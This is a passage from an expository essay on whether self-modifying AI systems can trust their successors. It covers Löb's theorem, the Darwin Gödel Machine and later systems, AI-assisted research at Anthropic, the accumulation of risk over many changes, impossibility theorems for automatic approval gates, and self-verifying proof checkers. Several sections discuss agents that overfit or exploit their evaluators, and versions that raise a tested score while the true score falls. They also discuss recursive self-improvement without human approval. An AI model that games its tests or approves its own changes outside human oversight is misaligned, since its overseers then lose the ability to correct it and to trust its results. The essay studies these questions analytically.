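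Yudkowsky replied that this argument would rule out all AI research. Every program is one of countless possible programs, yet ideas from one carry over to others. He said he would also welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy while preserving the prices of certain basic goods, because any exact model lets people state what it leaves out. He had found AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run, useful because its exactness helped him explain what he thought was wrong with it.

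They did not reach agreement, but Sinick said he would have to reconsider his view if there had been more progress towards general AI than he thought. He knew of no research programme with a reasonable chance of leading to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Sinick had cited in support, told one participant that his priorities would "almost certainly be different" if AI had a significant chance of arriving within a few decades.

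Sinick was right that the design was hard to foresee. The systems that arrived are large neural networks trained mostly on text, and they resemble neither MIRI's theorem-proving agents nor the collection of specialised modules that he thought most likely. His advice to wait looks weaker now, because it assumed that enough time for safety research would remain once the design was clear. Fallenstein argued for starting early because there might not be enough time, and AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors.

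### Whether the theorems apply to a neural network

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute probabilities for what comes next in a text. It has no axioms or rules of inference, so a natural objection is that Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

The objection is correct about Löb's theorem, which applies only to systems that meet conditions D1 to D3. A network may accept both p and "if p then q" and then deny q, which violates D2. It may assert something without asserting that it does so, which violates D1. It may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a network from stating that its later conclusions will mostly be right, or from acting on that statement.

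One can still apply Löb's theorem to the network, much as Schwarz applied it to people, by building a formal theory from its outputs. This requires a definite rule for which outputs count as assertions, so that a program could list them all. The theory consists of those assertions, PA, and everything that follows from them together. But if any of these assertions contradict each other, the theory proves every sentence, and the theorem no longer restricts anything. The obstacle doesn't apply to the network because its assertions don't meet the standards of proof. For the same reason, its assertion that it is reliable is only weak evidence that it is.

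Fallenstein gave a different answer, telling Muehlhauser that Löb's theorem is only one of a family of *diagonal arguments* that limit self-reference, and that similar arguments also apply to "simple-minded ways of doing probabilistic reasoning". She therefore thought the problem was unlikely to disappear by itself when agents stopped relying on proofs.

Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is the simplest argument of this kind. Given any list of such sequences, we can build a new one whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so the list is incomplete. Turing's proof that no procedure can always determine whether a program finishes has the same structure. Given such a procedure, someone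 could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the result predicts.

Turing's result matters most here because it concerns programs, not theories. A neural network running on a computer is a program, so the limit applies to it whether or not it has axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result, that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. A short argument shows why. For any program P, an agent could be changed so that the new version first runs P and, if P finishes, then behaves like the old version with one small bug removed. If we ignore the time P takes, the change is an improvement exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could always identify improvements could therefore always decide whether a program finishes, and Turing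 showed that no procedure can do that.

So no proof searcher, test or neural network can judge every possible change correctly. But such a system may decline to answer, or reject every change that it can't assess within an hour. Software engineers work under the same limit and still release programs that work. The earlier results on probability also suggest that a little imprecision can be enough to avoid a diagonal argument, since Armstrong's agents and logical inductors both avoid paradox this way. Fallenstein's answer gives good reason to expect difficulties for a system that needs complete and exact knowledge of its own reliability, but much less reason to expect them for one that only needs to be roughly right about the changes it actually considers.

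### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this more modest kind, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it rewrites its own code, but it uses tests instead of proofs. They argue that proof is impractical because the effect of a change depends on details that nobody can put into axioms. For example, a new tool for running tests might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

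The system starts with a single coding agent. This agent consists of a language model, whose parameters never change, and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. An archive stores the agents found so far. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, and proposes a new feature.
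3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child. The archive keeps the parent as it was.
4. The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries fifty more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents go on to a total of two hundred.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

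Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with different language models and on the benchmark those agents had not practised on. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
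|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, using the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

These gains came from practical changes. The agents learned to view and edit particular lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a task, and to have another model choose the best one. The gains carried over to other models because such changes help them too.

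The tests somewhat overstated the system's improvement. On the fifty Polyglot tasks that guided the search, its score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose by only 16.5 points, nearly a third less. This is probably because the search favoured agents that happened to suit those fifty tasks.

Two comparisons show what the design contributed. When the original agent made all the changes and was never improved by them, progress soon slowed. This result supports the method's underlying assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, a single bad change made later improvements harder.

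Some modified agents could no longer edit code. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both and lost the lineage that led to the best agent.

The archive is also why the system needs no self-trust. A parent never hands over control to its child, so if the child turns out to be useless, the system can choose the parent from the archive again. The parent agent in the dam example has no such protection, because if the dam bursts while its successor is in control, going back to the parent won't undo that. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, so mistakes could do little damage.

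The system also can't change its language model, its benchmarks or its rule for picking parent agents during a run. People chose all three. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the agents it produced still performed worse than the best commercial agents of the time.

Later systems search differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this productivity would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. The true value depends on agents that don't exist yet, so the system estimates it from the descendants it has already tested. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent learn from several tasks at once, and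 from how an agent in another line of descent handled the same task.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley version and 78.3 per cent for the Mendel version on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two versions used different language models, so the improvement may come more from the models than from the search.

Other researchers have tried to remove the fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems called Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that no system in actual use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They add that even the most sophisticated systems depend on outside benchmarks and on standards that people set. When language models revise their answers without outside feedback, the gains level off after a few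 rounds, and the answers often get worse. Some of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns much weaker models, so it may understate what current models can do alone.

### How AI companies improve their models

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its language model unchanged, while AI companies put most of their effort into improving the model itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text, and developers track the loss, a measure of how well it does this. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan notes that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They base this forecast on past experience and don't derive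 it from axioms.

AI systems now do much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code to order is the easier part of research. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

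In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (also reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is partly an AI system's judgement of AI work.

A small team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

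The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even if the low estimates are right, the company's AI systems are helping to build better ones, and that work proceeds through experiments and benchmarks.

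Claude leads its share of the research under human oversight, and The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. The company also said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, check its safety practices and report incidents.

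### Who approves the changes

This record is strong evidence against the idea that a system needs proofs to improve greatly. Coding agents more than doubled their scores by rewriting themselves, and AI companies now use their models to build better models without first settling how a reasoner can trust itself. These results would be hard to explain if the Löbian obstacle blocked useful self-modification in general.

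The obstacle, however, concerns an agent that has to approve its own successor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program that the agents can't edit runs the tests and keeps the archive. At Anthropic, people oversee the research and review code. In both cases something other than the agent decides what happens to a change, so the results are little evidence about an agent that decides alone. Such an agent would have to choose its own tests and decide how much a pass should count. If its judgement was poor, it might choose poor tests.

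Fallenstein argued in 2013 that tests could not settle the most important cases. An early rewrite has to give good results even after the system has become far more capable, and nobody can simulate that situation beforehand. Today's systems already present a milder form of this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

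Defenders of learning and testing can reply that nobody has to let a system approve its own changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent may suggest changes but can't alter its evaluator, its permissions or the means of shutting it down. Yang has not built it, but the principle is close to current practice. Kaplan likewise writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

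How long people can keep this role is less certain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic has described such a scenario, in which only computing power limits the pace. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company said that whether alignment could be solved in that case was "something we are least certain about". Steinhardt expected ordinary AI work to solve the problem of self-trust along the way, but so far it has avoided the problem by leaving approval to someone else.

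## Whether errors accumulate over many self-modifications, and whether a test can stop them

A test that is good enough for one change may not be good enough for a long series of them, because if each change carries a small risk of disaster, the total risk grows as the system keeps modifying itself. This was one of the main reasons Yudkowsky became interested in proofs. The replies to him, and a good deal of work from 2025 and 2026, concern whether a test can keep the total risk low.

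### A small risk taken a billion times

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argued that self-modifications should not each add a significant, independent chance of catastrophic failure. He meant changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as those to the code that represents or interprets an agent's goals. If a new sorting routine is faulty, the agent can go back to the old one, but an agent whose goals have changed may see no reason to change them back.

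His target was a billion successive modifications. If each one fails independently with probability p, the chance that N modifications all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN) when p is small.

| Risk per change | Chance of no failure in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Testing can hardly establish a risk as low as the one in the last row. A tester would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is that low, and would have to repeat them for the next change. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the agent will meet later.

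The total risk depends as much on the number of changes as on the risk of each. A thousand changes, each with a one-in-a-billion risk, add up to a risk of only one in a million. The argument applies mainly to a system that makes an enormous number of dangerous changes and cannot undo them. It applies less to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps earlier working versions and can return to them.

### What proofs leave to chance

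Suppose the agent accepts a change only if it has a proof, from a fixed set of axioms, that the change is safe. If the axioms are true, so is everything proved from them, and the billionth proof is as reliable as the first. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some axiom is false, that chance stays at 1 per cent however many changes the agent makes, because every proof relies on the same axioms.

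A risk shared across modifications can still be large. Hardly anyone doubts the axioms of arithmetic, but the agent also needs axioms about its hardware and surroundings. If one of these is false, the agent could use it to justify any number of harmful changes.

An electrical fault in the hardware could make the agent accept an invalid proof at any step. This risk does accumulate, but repeated checking makes it tiny. If one check goes wrong one time in a billion, three independent checks all go wrong one time in 10²⁷. Yudkowsky also expected the early self-modifications to take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

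Proofs do not protect against a wrong specification. If the formal statement of the goal leaves something out, a change can provably preserve the stated goal while damaging the intended one, and the same omission affects every later proof. The Löbian obstacle also remains, because the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that relying on its proofs adds no risk.

### Risks that shrink

Sinick replied that the risk at each step need not be tiny from the start, provided it falls fast enough. If the risks are 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, they never add up to more than about 1.1 per cent, however many steps there are. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the risks, even if they are not independent.

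The sum of the risks doesn't even have to be finite for failure to stay unlikely over a very long run. If the risk at step n is 0.01/n, the sum eventually exceeds any limit, but it grows so slowly that the chance of no failure in a billion independent steps is still about 81 per cent.

Another commenter asked why the risks would fall. The commenter considered two possible reasons, that people or other AI systems might solve the agent's problems for it or that it might have a very long time to solve them, and found neither plausible. Sinick replied that China's economy stagnated for a long time and then came much closer to growing continually, and he expected an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way.

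The arithmetic is right, but the analogy is weak support. A self-improving agent may get better at checking its changes, which would lower the risk, but the changes may also become harder to check, which would raise it. Sinick's reply shows that constant risk is an assumption, but does not establish what would make the risk fall.

### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt suggested a more general tool, the *martingale*, which is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. He thought a martingale could link the failures at different steps, so that any step towards failure is balanced by the chance of a step away from it. That could limit the total risk over extremely long periods, even with some randomness at every step.

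When others asked what the quantity would be, Fallenstein worked out an example. The leader of an intergalactic civilisation wants it to survive forever. Let X(t) be the share of the universe's resources that it controls at time t, between 0 and 1. If X ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the leader finds a strategy under which the expected share never falls. Then, for any later time t′, and given what the leader knows at time t:

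1. E[X(t′)] ≥ X(t), by the choice of strategy.
2. E[X(t′)] ≤ P(X(t′) > 0), because X is never more than 1 and adds nothing to the average when it is 0.
3. P(X(t′) > 0) ≥ X(t), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 holds for every later time, and a civilisation that has lost everything never recovers, so the chance that it survives forever is at least X(t). If it starts with 99 per cent of the resources, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving forever. To apply this to an AI, one replaces the share of resources with some measure of the AI's quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe.

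Fallenstein then complained that this mostly restates the problem. The aim was a positive probability of never failing, and the condition on X restates that aim slightly more specifically without providing a way to achieve it.

A calculation supports the complaint. Suppose X is 0.9 and the next change has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. To keep the expected value at 0.9, X must average 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909, if the change goes well. After ten such changes have gone well, X must average about 0.995, and after an eleventh it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The condition therefore rules out the constant risk that Yudkowsky was worried about, and allows only risks whose sum stays within a fixed limit, as in Sinick's series.

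Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can be valuable when the new form suggests ways to solve it. For example, an agent might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce its future risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky asked where the initial statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing could not provide them unless the agent kept facing the same kind of situation, because every change of context would invalidate the guarantee.

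Martingales do work well where engineers can write down how a system behaves. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, used them to limit the probability that a robot leaves a safe region. They look for a function B that is small where the robot starts and at least B₀ everywhere outside the region. Ideally B would never increase on average, but random disturbances usually make this impossible, so they let it rise by up to cₙ at step n. The probability of leaving the region within T steps is then at most

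(B(start) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / B₀.

If B starts at 0, rises by 0.01 per step and has a threshold of a million, the bound is 0.36 per cent after 360,000 steps, but reaches 100 per cent after 100 million. One of their examples is a pendulum balanced upright for an hour, which takes 360,000 steps. The method covers a long but limited period. It also needs equations for the robot's motion, and nobody has comparable equations for an agent that rewrites itself.

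### Giving each test a share of the allowed error

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines Sinick's shrinking risks with a martingale, and puts the martingale in the test instead of the agent. The system limits in advance its total risk of ever adopting a change that is no improvement, say to 5 per cent. It allots the kth test a risk of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 per cent, and the risks add up to 5 per cent over an endless series of tests.

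Each test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new version is better. Both versions attempt the same randomly chosen task. In one form of the test, the gambler's money grows by 20 per cent if only the new version succeeds, shrinks by 20 per cent if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. The first test therefore accepts the change at $40, the second at $120 and the tenth at $2,200.

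This largely answers Yudkowsky's arithmetic. The billionth test would require about $2 × 10¹⁹, but money that grows by a steady percentage reaches that amount in only about twelve times as many tasks as it takes to reach $40. This assumes that later improvements are as large as earlier ones. An improvement half the size takes roughly four times as many tasks to detect.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. A quick comparison on eight tasks let through at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. Their method let through none, and the final program solved 77.7 per cent of its tasks instead of 75.8, but the method used nearly nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test that allowed a 5 per cent error each time also let through none and used fewer comparisons, so the shrinking shares brought no visible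 benefit over only 40 changes.

The guarantee concerns the average score on a stated set of tasks, not the kind of failure Yudkowsky feared. A change that raises this average but causes a disaster in one situation in a billion would almost certainly pass the test. The tasks must also be a fresh random sample of the situations that matter, so his objection about changes of context still applies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that careful accounting of errors cannot repair a wrong objective.

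### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A *gate* is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. A statistical gate can make mistakes by chance. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate, even one that examines the code itself, can be right about every possible change.

In one model, agents are programs. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always halts after either accepting or rejecting q. V is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

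Suppose V is both. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so V has accepted a change that is no improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so V has rejected a real improvement.

V is wrong either way. The proof requires q to refer to its own code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists, much as the diagonal lemma does for self-referring sentences. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided some program scores higher than another.

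Zhang, Yuan and Zhang had already found that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result. They also ask whether an easier task is possible. A *searcher* receives a program that lists proposals and must return one improvement if the list contains any, without having to judge every proposal.

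This fails too. The counterexample is a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, q is no improvement. If it picks p or nothing, q was an improvement and the searcher missed it.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong verdict on any proposal at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a proposal by trying every possible sequence of tosses, then accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder for an opponent to write, but q still exists. The theorems concern only automatic procedures,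 so they don't cover a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that people judge every change correctly.

### When the tested score rises and the true score falls

The gate can judge perfectly if it uses a timed score, counting a program as successful only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The number of proposals and the time allowed to produce each one must also be limited. The searcher can then run every proposal and return the first that beats the current program. This search always finishes, and by the timed score it is both sound and complete, within the limit on proposals. The program q no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

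But a gate that is always right about the timed score can approve a series of changes that each make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
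| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version produces one slow correct answer faster but no longer produces another. The test measures the gain but not the loss, because the lost answer was already too late to earn credit.

The harm comes from a wrong specification, and it grows with every change. It does not involve chance or self-reference, so a limit on statistical errors would not help. Proofs that the timed score goes up would not help either.

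In this example, the true score can never fall below the tested score, because every answer that arrives in time is correct. The agent can lose only abilities that the test didn't credit. Many real tests don't limit the harm in this way, because a system can pass them without doing the task properly. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that agents selected by their test results can overfit to the test or lose earlier abilities.

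Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. In the table, version 0 would score ten and version 5 would score five under a long enough limit, which would reveal the decline. They do not establish how fast the decline could be if the system proposing the changes adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

### What a cautious gate gives up

The impossibility theorems rule out a gate that is both sound and complete, but safety requires only soundness. A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement is sound if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change that has such a proof, but no program can list exactly the real improvements. But there are infinitely many possible programs, so we can infer little from this about how many useful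 proposals the gate would miss in practice.

The program q is also an odd proposal, because its behaviour depends on the gate's verdict and it has to run the gate to learn that verdict. A gate with a time limit could reject q and still accept most ordinary improvements. Moser and colleagues regard q as a formal counterpart of systems that exploit their evaluators, but the resemblance is loose. To exploit an evaluator, a system only has to find something that the evaluator overrates, and it need not improve when rejected. The series of declining versions seems a better model of the practical danger.

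Some builders check a narrower property instead of judging improvement in general. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an automated checker examines every case in a limited model to confirm that actions cannot bypass the safety controls. Its builders also run the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure it can reject them. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets a system edit only approved components, and concedes that such restrictions "can reject useful but more invasive modifications".

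Caution can also stop improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. A gate accepts a change only if the gain on tasks the agent had failed outweighs the largest loss the gate allows on the others. Suppose it allows the average score on those other tasks to change by up to 3 points out of 100. An agent that fails 20 per cent of its tasks could then lose 2.4 points overall, so a gain of 3 points is enough, ignoring measurement error. An agent that fails only 2 per cent can gain at most 2 points but could lose 2.9, so the gate will never accept another change. Measuring the actual losses from each proposed change lets the agent improve further, though the remaining gains become smaller and harder to confirm.

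Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, finds a similar limit for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe by their features. If some safe and unsafe changes look alike, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. When the risk permitted on the nth proposal falls as fast as 1/n², for example, the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite. In one example with a million proposals and a total risk budget of 1, the best such gate accepts about 87 safe changes. A gate that instead proves changes safe would accept 500,000 if it succeeded for half of the safe ones.

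The calculation assumes that the gate's evidence is equally informative for every change. Wu and colleagues prove that their kind of test also eventually stops accepting changes if each test can use only a fixed number of yes-or-no observations. But with 512 observations per test, their upper limit on the expected number of accepted changes is 5 per cent of 2⁵¹², which is too large to matter in practice. They note that gathering more evidence for later tests may avoid the limit.

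Scrivens's proof-based gate approves a change if it moves the system's parameters a short enough distance. If the present parameters are safe by a margin m, and moving them a distance d changes the system's behaviour by at most L × d, then any move shorter than m/L is safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted about 35 per cent of safe changes. For changes on that scale, however, Scrivens had to estimate L instead of proving a value for it. If the estimate is too low, the gate's proofs start from a false axiom, and the same error affects every approval.

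## What proof checkers and AI mathematicians do in practice

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. A mistake in the checker casts doubt on every theorem it has accepted, so the people who build checkers have tried to prove them correct. They have often used the same checker to do this, and so have run into the limits that Gödel's theorem places on self-proof. How they dealt with those limits is evidence of how much they restrict practical work. The AI systems that now write formal proofs also provide some evidence about whether capable reasoners turn to logic.

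### Checkers that verify themselves

Most checkers keep the code that has to be right in a small part, the *kernel*. The kernel of HOL Light, a checker for higher-order logic, has only about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this code. If HOL Light's logic is consistent, HOL Light cannot prove that it is, so Harrison gave two proofs that come close. One uses HOL Light unchanged and shows that its logic is consistent without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. The other shows that the full logic is consistent, but needs an extra axiom that provides a much larger universe of sets. In both, the theory used for the proof is stronger than the theory it proves consistent, as on the ladder of theories that starts from PA.

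The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) did similar work for Rocq, a checker based on *type theory*, in which a proof is an expression and the statement it proves is the expression's type. Checking a proof means checking that the expression has that type, and the checker often has to simplify expressions before it can compare them. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Rocq's core theory in Rocq, and proved that it accepts exactly the expressions that have the claimed type. They took as an axiom that simplifying a correctly typed expression always ends. This axiom implies that the theory is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would simplify to an expression of a kind that doesn't exist. Rocq therefore can't prove the axiom for a theory as strong as its own.

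Harrison's second result should reassure someone who trusts higher-order logic but worries about a slip in the 400 lines of code, because most such slips would have made the proof fail. It won't reassure someone who doubts the logic itself, since the proof assumes more than it sets out to prove.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended this approach in 2015 to programs that replace themselves. If a program installs a new version of itself because HOL proves the new version safe, it must be able to infer a statement φ from "HOL proves φ". Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a large cardinal exists and used it to build a model of HOL, a collection of sets in which HOL's axioms are true, inside the proof checker HOL4. Whatever HOL proves is then true in the model. For a given φ, their software also proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so φ follows.

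"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" presents logical tools for a program that approves new versions of itself, but not a program that improves itself. Assuming one large cardinal justifies trust in the new version's proofs, as long as those proofs do not use the cardinal themselves. If the new version must also approve a successor in this way, it needs a large cardinal of its own, so the paper assumes an infinite hierarchy of them to cover longer chains.

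### A false disproof in Lean

Lean, the checker behind many of the AI proofs of 2026, is also based on type theory. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original. Carneiro had also begun to prove the new checker correct, but he had found an error in his earlier work on Lean's theory. As a result, several theorems became conjectures again. The correctness proof needs one of them, which states that all the types of an expression are equivalent.

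The error did not affect Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's theory, as it then stood, is consistent. That proof assumes ZFC together with any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, a kind of large cardinal. This assumption is hardly stronger than necessary, since *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and set theory with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician moving from ZFC to Lean therefore loses no theorems of this kind.

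The most serious failure of Lean's kernel so far came from a bug, not from these assumptions. In July 2026 Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received the bug report. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, because the version used had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed in a later version.

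Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof checkers for decades, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although those mistakes came from a deliberate search and no false theorem had depended on them.

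Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof of its own correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes how he first tried to avoid proving anything general. He had Claude write a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system. If this checker accepted a proof, one could trust that proof without trusting the checker as a whole. But the justifications made the checker too slow to be practical, and Breitner gave it up.

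Weaver's spaceship builder faces the same choice. Breitner's experience suggests that general trust in a reasoning method is useful in practice, because without it each conclusion takes separate work.

His next attempt, con-leche, was the first Lean checker written in Lean to come with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, provided the set theory is consistent. Despite the extra guarantee, con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

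This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel, which had contained the bugs, checks the proof that con-leche is consistent. A remaining bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But the proof would have to exploit that bug, and Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. This protects against bugs in the software that runs Lean programs. Such a proof compares two programs, so it doesn't have to assume that any theory is consistent. Schmidhuber's relaxed rule lets an agent replace a sorting routine on the same grounds.

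Because of Gödel's theorem, the builders of each of these projects had to make one extra assumption. They could accept it because they already believed enough set theory to justify it, and because they, not the checker, decided whether to adopt the result. This is strong evidence that the limits on self-proof do not hinder ordinary verification, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has to approve its successors alone, because in these projects someone outside the system could always supply the missing belief.

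### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

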